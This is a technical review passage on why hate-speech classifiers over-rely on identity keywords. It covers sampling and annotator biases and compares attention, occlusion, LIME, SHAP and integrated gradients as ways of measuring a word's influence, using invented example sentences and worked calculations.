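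The classifier was a convolutional neural network, an older design that can take neighboring words into account. Dixon and colleagues argue that it overgeneralized because its training data had too few harmless comments with these terms, so it had "no error signal" that would require it to use context. To test this explanation, they trained one version of the model with 4,620 additional passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They chose the passages so that these terms were no more common in toxic comments than in others of similar length. A control version received 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything".

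They then added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the model trained on balanced data. Overall AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. Since the control received just as much new text, the improvement must come from which words the new text contained. The imbalance therefore caused part of the bias, but over two thirds of the unevenness remained after balancing, possibly because encyclopedia articles contain few sentences in which people describe themselves.

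### Football, Hollywood and other accidents of sampling

Sampling can also turn words unrelated to any group into keywords. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, the one researchers used most often at the time, contains many tweets about whether women should be football commentators. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked its words by PMI with the abusive label, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the top four. In the Founta dataset, which is closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were nearly all insults, slurs and swear words.

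They then trained FastText, a simple and fast text classifier, on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". The classifier labeled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were. The gap between training and use is about as large here as in the invented example.

Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 original search terms lowered it to 76.3. Most of the performance therefore did not depend on these words, although others like them remained. Part of it may have come from individual users' writing habits, since two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of the racist ones. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was one of the most predictive words because of the prejudice that Jews control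 the media.

Wiegand and colleagues also tested each model on the other five datasets. The last column averages their results.

| Training dataset | Starting point | F1 in-domain | Mean F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Random sample | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Random sample | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (various sources) | Random sample | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Searches or topics | 80.5 | 58.4 |
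| Warner (various sources) | Searches or topics | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Searches or topics | 70.4 | 62.6 |

The models trained on data collected by search did worse on other datasets, as one would expect if they had learned patterns introduced by the search. But two of the three had also scored much lower in-domain. The Waseem model lost the most (22 points) and the Kumar model the least (8 points), so the sampling method alone does not predict how much a model loses.

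This comparison is also limited because the six datasets come from different websites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of the source from that of the sampling method by drawing both random and topic-based samples from the same collections. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Changing the source therefore affected F1 more than changing the sampling method. But their topic-based samples came from existing collections, so they could not reproduce the effects of a live search. They also did not check for false positives on the topic words, which are the most direct evidence of a shortcut in Wiegand and colleagues' study.

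Skewed collection is not limited to English. Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, compared eleven datasets in seven languages with the keywords that researchers use to collect such data. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and measured how similar each topic's words were to the keywords. Let T be the number of topics, n the number of words w in each topic, m the number of keywords k, and sim the cosine similarity of two words' vectors. Their two measures are:

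B1 = (1/T) Σ over topics [ (1/nm) Σⱼ Σₗ sim(wⱼ, kₗ) ]

B2 = (1/T) Σ over topics [ maxⱼ,ₗ sim(wⱼ, kₗ) ]

Suppose a dataset has one topic with two words, and their similarities to two keywords are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. B1 is the average similarity, 0.4, and B2 is the highest, 0.9. A high B1 means the dataset as a whole is similar to the keywords, and a high B2 means the keywords, or very similar words, appear in its topics.

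Ousidhoum and colleagues found that B2 was generally higher than B1, because keywords tended to appear in the topics regardless of the dataset. For one English and one Arabic dataset, they replaced the general keyword list with the terms that each dataset's creators had used, and the scores changed by at most 0.03. They take this as a sign that datasets in these languages are very similar despite their different search terms, but it could also mean that the measures are not very sensitive. For the French dataset, B1 was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. They trained no classifier, so their results concern how researchers collect data and not what models learn from it.

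In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found that, across twelve languages and countries, models did better on random tweets where existing datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (r = 0.76). The amount of labeled data did not correlate significantly with performance. Twelve cases are few, and the countries differ in other ways, but the result suggests that more data of the same kind would not help much.

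### The annotators' part

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of bias against identity terms: the people who write the posts, the way researchers select the posts, and the people who label them. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Davani, Atari and colleagues studied bias from the labelers in three steps.

Researchers first asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups on warmth and competence and to label 56 posts from Gab that mentioned these groups. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, participants labeled 3% more of the posts about that group as hateful. Participants seemed slightly more alert to attacks on groups they respected.

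In the second step, Davani and colleagues used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts labeled by 18 trained research assistants. They estimated stereotypes from how close the word vector for a group's name was to the vectors for words about warmth and competence. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. They were also more likely to label posts as hateful when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as less competent, the opposite of what the untrained participants did.

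Finally, they fine-tuned BERT on this corpus 100 times with different random splits. Its false positive ratio averaged 0.58 across group terms and ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual", though some terms were very rare. The model made more false positives and more false negatives for groups stereotyped as colder and less competent.

The study counted errors against the annotators' own majority labels, so a model that copied their prejudices perfectly would have made no errors. These results therefore don't show that BERT copied those prejudices. Inconsistent labels are a more likely link between the prejudices and the errors, since they make it harder to learn which posts about a group are hateful. Another explanation is that people attack these groups more often. The analysis adjusted for the number of posts that mention a group but not for the share that are hateful, and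 Dixon and colleagues found that an imbalance in that share causes bias.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A model may learn some associations before fine-tuning starts. If people often write about a group in hostile terms, the model may learn related vectors for the group's name and the hostile words during pre-training. Davani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models link phrases about people with disabilities to negative words.

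In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) examined how much pre-training contributes to hate speech detection. They froze 84 snapshots of RoBERTa, saved at successive points in its pre-training, and trained only a small classifier on top of each. On all seven datasets, performance usually peaked at the second or third snapshot and then fell. They suggest that a model that has not yet fully learned standard English may suit noisy posts better.

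The early snapshots may also have already represented which words were in a post, and this may have been enough to predict most labels. Masud and colleagues did not measure reliance on keywords, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes all the weights, which may give a fully pre-trained network an advantage that their frozen snapshots could not show.

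More recent pre-training text did not reliably help either. Versions of RoBERTa trained on text from late 2022 did much better than the 2019 original on only three of the seven datasets, most of which were older than the new text. With BERT frozen, changing only the random starting values moved macro-F1 on one dataset from 0.647 to 0.731, so a gap of a few points between two models trained once each may be due to chance.

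Settings that worked better on one dataset also worked better on another. Masud and colleagues took the settings that gave BERTweet, a model pre-trained on tweets, its best and worst results on a dataset of offensive tweets, and tested both on a different dataset. The best settings scored 0.491 and the worst 0.435, both poor results.

### Whether another architecture would help

If models rely on single words because they neglect sentence structure, giving them that structure should help. Mastromattei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Syntax and prejudice* with KERM-HATE, which combines BERT's output with a representation of each sentence's grammatical tree. Trained on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for BERT alone. It then labeled new posts about the film *Black Is King* and the 2020 US election. Four annotators reviewed 25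 of these labels, along with the parts of each sentence that had influenced them, and on average judged that 55% were based on bias. The model labeled "Max is an African boy" as offensive but "Max is an American boy" as neither offensive nor hateful.

The training data should have made the model less likely to rely on keywords, because every tweet, hateful or not, came from a search for hate terms. Mastromattei and colleagues chose the dataset partly for this reason. But collecting all the tweets this way doesn't balance the identity terms between hateful and non-hateful tweets, and a tweet's syntax tree still contains its words, so a model that uses the tree can still rely on them.

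A side experiment suggests that attention to sentence structure helps a model little on the Davidson dataset. When Mastromattei and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of every tweet, BERT's macro-F1 fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. On the Waseem data it fell from 0.50 to 0.33, so word order mattered more there. However, these BERT models were weak. Their accuracy on the Davidson tweets was 67%, below the 77% they would have reached by calling every tweet offensive. A better-trained BERT might have made more use of word order. KERM-HATE also includes BERT, so the experiment shows that adding grammar was not enough, but it doesn't show that a purely grammatical model would fail in the same way.

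Later work on stronger pre-training has found a similar result for identity terms. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had an LLM propose surface patterns in a training set, such as the presence of certain words, and write a small program to detect each one. They kept the patterns statistically associated with a label. Another LLM then rewrote texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and they checked whether the classifier's output changed.

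On CivilComments, a toxicity dataset with about 269,000 training comments, this process found ten patterns, six of which contained identity terms. BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten when the rewriting removed co-occurring patterns together. When it removed one pattern at a time, BERT still relied on nine. Rewriting can change other things about a comment, so these tests probably overstate the effect of any single word.

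RoBERTa has the same basic architecture as BERT but had more extensive pre-training. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, a separate task, it did not rely on three patterns that led BERT to wrong answers. It had no such advantage with identity terms. On the group of comments where each model did worst, RoBERTa was right 55.7% of the time and BERT 59.0%. More pre-training may teach a model enough grammar to avoid some shortcuts, but it can't teach it that a dataset's share of toxic comments about gay people is unusual.

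If each dataset leaves its own associations in a model, those associations might identify the data the model was trained on. *idSCD* (2026) proposes recording how strongly a model links each keyword to each label and using the resulting table as a fingerprint of the dataset.

However, models don't learn to rely on every association in their training data. In the sentence-pair task, Ravuru and Srivastava found a combination of words that multiplied the odds of one label by ten, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Word counts can therefore help identify shortcuts a model might have learned, but only tests on the model can confirm that it learned them.

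## What attention to keywords shows

One way to test a model for keyword bias is to record which words its attention heads weight most heavily. If those words are mostly slurs and group names, the model appears to rely on keywords. Peña-Sarracén and Rosso (2023) ran this test in *Systematic keyword and bias analyses in hate speech detection*. They found that most of the words their models attended to were not hateful, but that the models were still biased towards keywords.

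### Attention and bias in the same models

Peña-Sarracén and Rosso extracted keywords from three well-known datasets with a metric that favors words common in hateful posts and accounts for how each word is distributed between the classes. They then compared these keywords with the words that two Transformer models trained to detect hate speech attended to most. In their abstract, they describe it as surprising that over 50% of the words the models attended to most were not hateful, and that the extracted keywords included more hateful words.

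They also measured the models' bias towards the extracted keywords with two metrics, and both models appeared biased. They tried two remedies. The one highlighted in the abstract, fine-tuning on hateful texts that contain none of the keywords, could reduce the bias and improve performance.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many words per post count as salient. Suppose a post has 20 words, one of them a slur, and the five words with the most attention count as salient. At least 80% of the salient words are not hateful, even if the slur receives 99% of the attention. The share of hateful words in ordinary posts matters too. If 5% of all words are hateful but 40% of the salient ones are, hateful words are eight times as common among the salient words as in the posts, even though most salient words are not hateful.

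Keywords such as "Muslim" and "border" are not hateful in themselves, so the figure for hateful words may understate how many of the salient words were keywords.

The result for the remedy fits how a model learns to rely on a keyword. Suppose 600 of 1,000 training posts with a keyword are hateful, and 400 of 9,000 posts without it are. The odds that a post is hateful are 1.5 with the keyword and 0.047 without it, a ratio of 32. If researchers add 1,000 hateful posts without the keyword, the odds without it rise to 1,400/8,600, or 0.163, and the ratio falls to 9. The keyword is then weaker evidence of hate, and the model has to use other signs of hate to fit the new posts.

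However, 60% of the posts with the keyword are still hateful, so adding hateful posts without it does not directly teach the model to lower its scores for harmless posts that contain it. Dixon and colleagues' remedy for Wikipedia comments was instead to add harmless texts that contained the terms. Hateful posts without keywords should mainly help a model find hate it would otherwise miss. They would reduce false positives only if learning about contempt from them also helped the model recognize when contempt is absent.

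### What xList-Hate says about the study

In *xList-Hate*, Girón and colleagues cite Peña-Sarracén and Rosso for the claims that Transformer classifiers give "disproportionate attention to hate-associated tokens" even when these are not decisive, and that such models often concentrate their attention on a narrow set of keywords. The study's abstract reports neither. The figure of 50% is not evidence for either claim, though both could still be true, because a single slur can receive nearly all the attention in a post even when most of the salient words are harmless.

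This mismatch matters less for Girón and colleagues' wider argument that supervised classifiers learn shortcuts and therefore fail on new data. That argument depends on keywords changing the output, and the bias result is evidence that they do. Attention would add little, because how much a model attends to a word is not a reliable measure of how much it uses that word.

### Why attention and influence come apart

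Because an attention head adds up weighted value vectors, a token's contribution to the head's output is:

contribution = attention weight × value vector

We can reduce the vector to one number by measuring how far it points in the direction that raises the "hateful" score. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and a [slur] a weight of 0.1, and their values in that direction are 0.1 and 5. "The" contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the slur contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The slur has a ninth of the weight but contributes more than five times as much. If its value were −5, it would lower the score by 0.5, but a map of the attention weights would look the same.

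A pattern like this could explain how Peña-Sarracén and Rosso's models attend mostly to harmless words and are still biased towards keywords. But their abstract reports no test of this explanation, and there are other possible explanations.

Even a word's contribution doesn't show how the output would change if we deleted the word. The head's total output in the example is 0.59. Deleting the slur leaves all the attention on "the" and lowers the output to 0.1, while deleting "the" leaves all the attention on the slur and raises the output to 5. Deleting "the" has a much larger effect, even though its contribution was small, because it had most of the attention and so diluted the slur's contribution. In a real model, deleting a word also changes the vectors of the other words, so the result is even harder to predict from the weights.

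*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports a preliminary check of this problem on a few sentences. Raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two tokens on the output. The gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights, which measure how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly, correlated more strongly. In the example above, if each weight is treated as separate, these gradients are 0.1 for "the" and 5 for the slur, so they reflect the difference in value that the weights leave out.

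#### Special tokens

The attention weights of a head always add up to 1, even when nothing in a post is relevant to that head. Much of the attention may then go to special tokens such as the classification token. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Portuguese BERT model. For a sentence that means "It could only be a woman driving like that", the classification token received 63% of the attention in the head examined.

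To compare words, researchers may drop the special tokens and rescale the remaining weights. In this sentence, rescaling would raise a word's weight from 0.11 to 0.30. Its rank among the words would not change, but its weight might now pass a fixed threshold for salience.

#### Mixing across layers

Attention weights in the last layer apply to positions in the text, and by then the vector at each position contains information from other words. Suppose the classification token gives "agree" a weight of 0.5 and "Muslim" a weight of 0.1 in the last layer. If the vector at "agree" took 60% of its content from "Muslim" in the layer below, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of what reaches the classification token comes from "Muslim" through "agree", three times as much as comes directly. This calculation ignores the value vectors. It also ignores the vector that each position carries over from the previous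 layer, which attention weights don't measure.

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that deep contextualization, meaning many rounds of mixing, makes attention less similar to human reasoning. It gives this as a reason that methods for making attention more plausible to people hardly transfer to Transformers.

#### The choice of layer and head

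Researchers have to choose which of BERT's 144 attention heads to examine. Some average all the heads in the last layer, while Eilertsen and colleagues used a single head in layer 8. They compared its attention with rationales, the words that annotators had marked as the reason for a label. In BERT with ordinary fine-tuning on HateXplain, the correlation was −0.084, so the head gave the marked words no more weight than the others. In the Portuguese model it was −0.385. That model still reached a macro-F1 of 0.903, so it classified posts well even though this head did not concentrate on the marked words.

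The way attention is extracted can greatly affect how well it matches the rationales. Token F1, which measures how well the highlighted words match the marked ones, was 0.122 for ordinary BERT in this experiment. For comparison, Eilertsen and colleagues include earlier results for BERT on the same dataset, where it was 0.497. Neither model had been trained to match the rationales. The data splits and the rules for highlighting words may also have differed, so the choice of head may not explain the whole gap.

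The attention heads with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that matter most. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws this conclusion from 2019 studies in which researchers disabled heads and measured how much performance fell.

An attention head may focus on the right words even when people would not highlight them. Eilertsen and colleagues give the example "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". The ordinary BERT head gave the most weight to "you", "go" and "back". After they trained attention to follow human rationales, most of the weight moved to "all" and "hate". They regard this as an improvement, but "hate" is negated here, and the attack is in "go back". Function words can be part of an insult, but someone who only counted hateful words among the salient ones would dismiss this attention as irrelevant.

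### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it generally does not. They tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top that averages the results. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) agreed with them on more than the two titles suggest, but replied that the argument depends on what one means by explanation and that some of the experiments did not support it.

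#### Should attention agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace assumed that, if attention explains an output, the words with the most attention should also be the most important by other measures. They used the gradient, which is how much the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when they delete the word. They compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

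On the text classification tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For film reviews it was 0.37, which means that the two rankings agreed on about 68% of the pairs. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was similar or lower. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

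Wiegreffe and Pinter found these experiments convincing. Gradients and leave-one-out may still be the wrong standard, though, and Jain and Wallace themselves say that these measures are not enough to interpret a model. Deleting a word can have an effect that differs greatly from the word's contribution, as the example with "the" and the slur shows.

Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging. On the same tasks, its τ between attention and gradients was between 0.65 and 0.81, so attention was a much better guide when each position contained information about only one word. A Transformer mixes information from different words in every layer, which makes it closer to the BiLSTM in this respect, but Jain and Wallace did not test one.

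#### Should different attention give a different output?

Jain and Wallace's other main assumption is that changing the attention weights should change the output. If the output stays the same, they argue, the alternative weights explain it equally well. They found such alternatives very often. In one negative film review, for example, the model attended strongly to "waste", but other weights that favored "was" left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

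Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of attention weights lead to the same result, even though the model computed only one of them.

This reply is reasonable if attention is supposed to describe how the model arrived at its output. It is less useful for showing keyword bias, which is a claim about what would happen if the keyword were absent or the context different. If a model would give the same score with its attention on "was", its attention to "waste" does not show that the score depended on "waste", and the same applies to attention to a slur.

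#### Can attention be changed separately from the model?

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights for each text, leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all the others, so weights that no trained model would produce are not a serious alternative. They therefore trained complete models to give nearly the same outputs as the originals with attention as different as possible. They succeeded, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

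They also tested whether the attention weights contained useful information. They built a simple network that processes each word without its context and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table shows the network's F1 on four tasks. Two involve diagnoses in hospital records, one involves sentiment in single sentences, and one involves sentiment in full film reviews.

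| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The weights from the ordinary BiLSTM were more useful than equal weights on every task, so they were not arbitrary. The alternative weights were much worse on three tasks but just as good on anemia, so Jain and Wallace's objection still partly holds for that task.

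When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the BiLSTM to weight all words equally, its F1 on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that attention can't be expected to explain the output of a model that doesn't need it. Attention did matter on the diabetes dataset, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. But even there, Jain and Wallace's average τ between attention and gradients was only 0.38 for one class and 0.47 for the other, so unneeded attention can't be the whole reason for the weak agreement.

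Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model eight times, each with different random starting values. Attention stayed fairly similar on the sentence task but varied considerably on the diabetes task for patients without the diagnosis. A researcher who reports that a hate speech model attends to a certain word should therefore check whether a second training run gives the same result.

#### From recurrent networks to Transformers

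Neither paper tested Transformers or hate speech. Jain and Wallace's closest data to hate speech was a set of tweets about the side effects of medicines. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a later survey, cites several studies that judged that standard attention methods cannot truly explain a model's decisions. It adds that Transformer heads encode much more than the importance of words.

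Eilertsen and colleagues ran an experiment close to the test Wiegreffe and Pinter asked for, though for a different purpose. They retrained BERT with increasing pressure on one attention head to match human rationales. The correlation between the head's attention and the rationales rose from −0.084 to 0.649, while macro-F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. The head's attention could therefore change almost completely with little effect on overall performance. The experiment shows only that this head's attention was a poor guide to how well the model worked, because the models may still have disagreed on individual posts and the other 143 heads could have compensated.

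### Attention compared with SHAP on hate speech

Plausible explanations are easy to confuse with faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people would consider a good reason, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. An attention map that highlights a slur is plausible whether or not the slur affected the score. Researchers usually test plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with human rationales, and faithfulness by removing those words and measuring how much the model's confidence changes.

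SHAP is a widely used alternative to attention that measures the effect of words on the output. For each word, it considers every possible subset of the other words and asks how much the output changes when the word joins them. The word's score is a weighted average of these changes:

φᵢ = Σ over S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a subset that does not contain word i, and f(S) is the model's output when it receives only the words in S. Suppose a model gives "Muslims are vermin" a score of 0.9. With "vermin" hidden the score is 0.3, with "Muslims" hidden it is 0.4, and with both hidden it is 0.1. If "are" is never hidden, "Muslims" adds 0.2 on its own and 0.5 when "vermin" is present, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.35. "Vermin" adds 0.3 on its own and 0.6 when "Muslims" is present, so its score is 0.45. The two scores add up to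 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Longer texts have too many subsets to test, so software estimates the scores from a sample.

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026), Firmawan and Darnoto compared the two methods on four Transformers. They fine-tuned the models on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset to separate hate speech from everything else. For attention, they averaged the weights from the classification token across all heads in the last layer. They then masked the one, three or five highest-ranked tokens in each of 200 test tweets. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence, in percent.

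| Model | SHAP, one token | Attention, one token | SHAP, five tokens | Attention, five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.2 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 16.8 | 9.4 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 12.6 | 7.9 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 18.1 | 10.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

Masking the words that SHAP ranked highest changed the output about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as masking those with the most attention. One would expect SHAP to do better, but the test also favors it, because SHAP computes its scores by masking tokens and so measures almost the same thing as the test. The study doesn't report the effect of masking random tokens, so we can't tell how much better attention did than chance. Masking five tokens, nearly a quarter of an average tweet in this dataset, would probably change the output whichever tokens they were.

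The reported performance figures also appear inconsistent. Only 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 94.2% of the time. DeBERTa, the best of the four models, had an accuracy of 91.3%. With that accuracy and that share of hateful tweets, its macro-F1 could be at most about 0.76, but Firmawan and Darnoto report 0.898. At least one of these figures must be wrong or describe a different test set, so the exact percentages in the table deserve little weight.

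*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with three methods other than SHAP. LIME hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Gradient×input multiplies each token's embedding by its gradient, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The comparison used HateXplain and BullySent, a dataset of about 6,500 posts that mix Hindi and English. In the table, overlap is token F1 with human rationales, and drop is the fall in confidence after removing the highest-ranked words.

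| Method | HateXplain, overlap | HateXplain, drop | BullySent, overlap | BullySent, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient×input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

On HateXplain, attention matched the rationales best and came second on the removal test, but on BullySent it came last on that test. No method did best throughout, so a good result for attention on one dataset does not guarantee a good result on another.

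Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each row of the table, with a penalty when the explanation from that row's method departed from the human rationales. The scores therefore do not describe attention in an ordinary classifier. The researchers did not score the explanations of the model trained without a penalty, which is the one that matters for judging whether existing classifiers rely on keywords.

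Attention trained to match human rationales can still be less faithful than SHAP. On the Portuguese dataset, Eilertsen and colleagues' trained attention had a token F1 of 0.745 with the human rationales, compared with 0.683 for SHAP on an ordinary version of the same model. But removing the words highlighted by attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.454, while removing those highlighted by SHAP lowered it by 0.846. The two versions were trained differently, which may explain part of the gap. A moderator shown both explanations would probably prefer the attention map, even though its highlighted words had less effect on the prediction.

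## How far keywords drive the output

A direct way to test whether a keyword affects a classifier's output is to change the word and run the classifier again. The word's influence is the resulting change in output. It depends on what replaces the word and on the rest of the sentence, and the main attribution methods differ in how they handle each.

### One sentence, two models

Suppose two classifiers both give "Muslims are vermin" a 0.9 probability of being hateful. We measure each word's influence by replacing it with several harmless alternatives and averaging the outputs. The numbers below are invented.

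| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are vermin" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Without the keyword, as in "Wasps are vermin" | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The keyword in a neutral context, as in "Muslims are neighbors" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Neither, as in "Wasps are insects" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Which model seems to depend more on the keyword varies with the context. Replacing the keyword in the attack lowers the output by 0.5 in model A and by 0.2 in model B, but in a neutral context the keyword raises the output by only 0.2 in A (from 0.1 to 0.3) and by 0.5 in B. With a threshold of 0.5, A flags only the attack, while B also flags the texts about the wasps and the neighbors.

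Model A is the better classifier because a group's name should affect its output for an attack but not for a harmless post. To show keyword bias, researchers therefore need to measure the keyword's effect in harmless contexts.

### Removing a word

The simplest attribution method, occlusion, blanks out the word:

influence = s(post) − s(post with the word blanked out)

Here, s is the classifier's score. The blank may be BERT's mask token or a vector of zeros, or the software may delete the word and close the gap. The method assumes that the classifier treats a blank as missing information, but a classifier fine-tuned only on complete posts has not been trained to do this.

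*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Someone fine-tunes BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each output by masking the word. Every explanation depends on the model's output when the input is only a mask token, and that input never occurred in fine-tuning. The output therefore largely reflects the model's starting weights and training settings rather than what it learned about sentiment.

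One study compared five ways of removing words by applying each to a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measuring how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when the words were masked or attention to them was blocked. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than masking did. Filling the gaps with words to which a language model assigned high probability was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual a text is for a model, because a fluent replacement can change the correct label.

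Hase and colleagues then fine-tuned models on additional copies of the training texts with half or more of the words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and removing words had less effect than in ordinary models. On a dataset of yes/no questions, removing the most influential words that a random search found lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and 32 points in the retrained ones. Some of the effect in ordinary models may therefore arise because they were not trained on texts with gaps, although the retrained models may also have learned to predict from fewer words. The same doubt applies to Firmawan and Darnoto's comparison of SHAP and attention, which relied on masking.

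### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides random words in a post and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs. Each word's coefficient is its score. Versions closer to the original post get more weight in the fit. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. A cap on the number of words keeps the formula short enough to read.

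LIME can expose crude shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, but 99% of the training texts that contained it were in the atheism class.

The linear formula assumes that, near the original post, each word adds a fixed amount to the output. This fails when a word's effect depends on which other words are present. If LIME weighted all four rows of the table equally, "Muslims" would score 0.35 and "vermin" 0.45 in both models. If it gave almost no weight to the row with both words replaced, "Muslims" would score 0.5 in model A and 0.2 in model B. The scores therefore depend on σ, which the user sets.

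They also depend on which versions the software happens to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting the formula.

SHAP derives its weights from three properties, whereas LIME's weights are a choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that SHAP is the only method of its type with all three. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, absent words score zero, and a word's score never falls if a change to the model leaves the word's contribution the same or larger in every context. Even with these properties, SHAP gives "Muslims" the same score, 0.35, in models A and B, because it averages the keyword's effects in the two contexts. Those effects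 are 0.5 and 0.2 in A, and 0.2 and 0.5 in B.

SHAP also needs the model's average output when only some of the words are known. Calculating this properly would require knowing which words tend to occur together, so Lundberg and Lee suggest simplifying by treating the words as independent. But words in real posts depend on each other. Replacing "puttana" in "porca puttana" with a random word produces a phrase that hardly any Italian would write, so the model's output for it may mean little.

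Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, addresses a weakness of plain gradients, which can be zero once the output has leveled off. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x accounts for the whole output. A post with five slurs could put a classifier in the same position. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline x′, such as vectors of zeros, to the actual input x:

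IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

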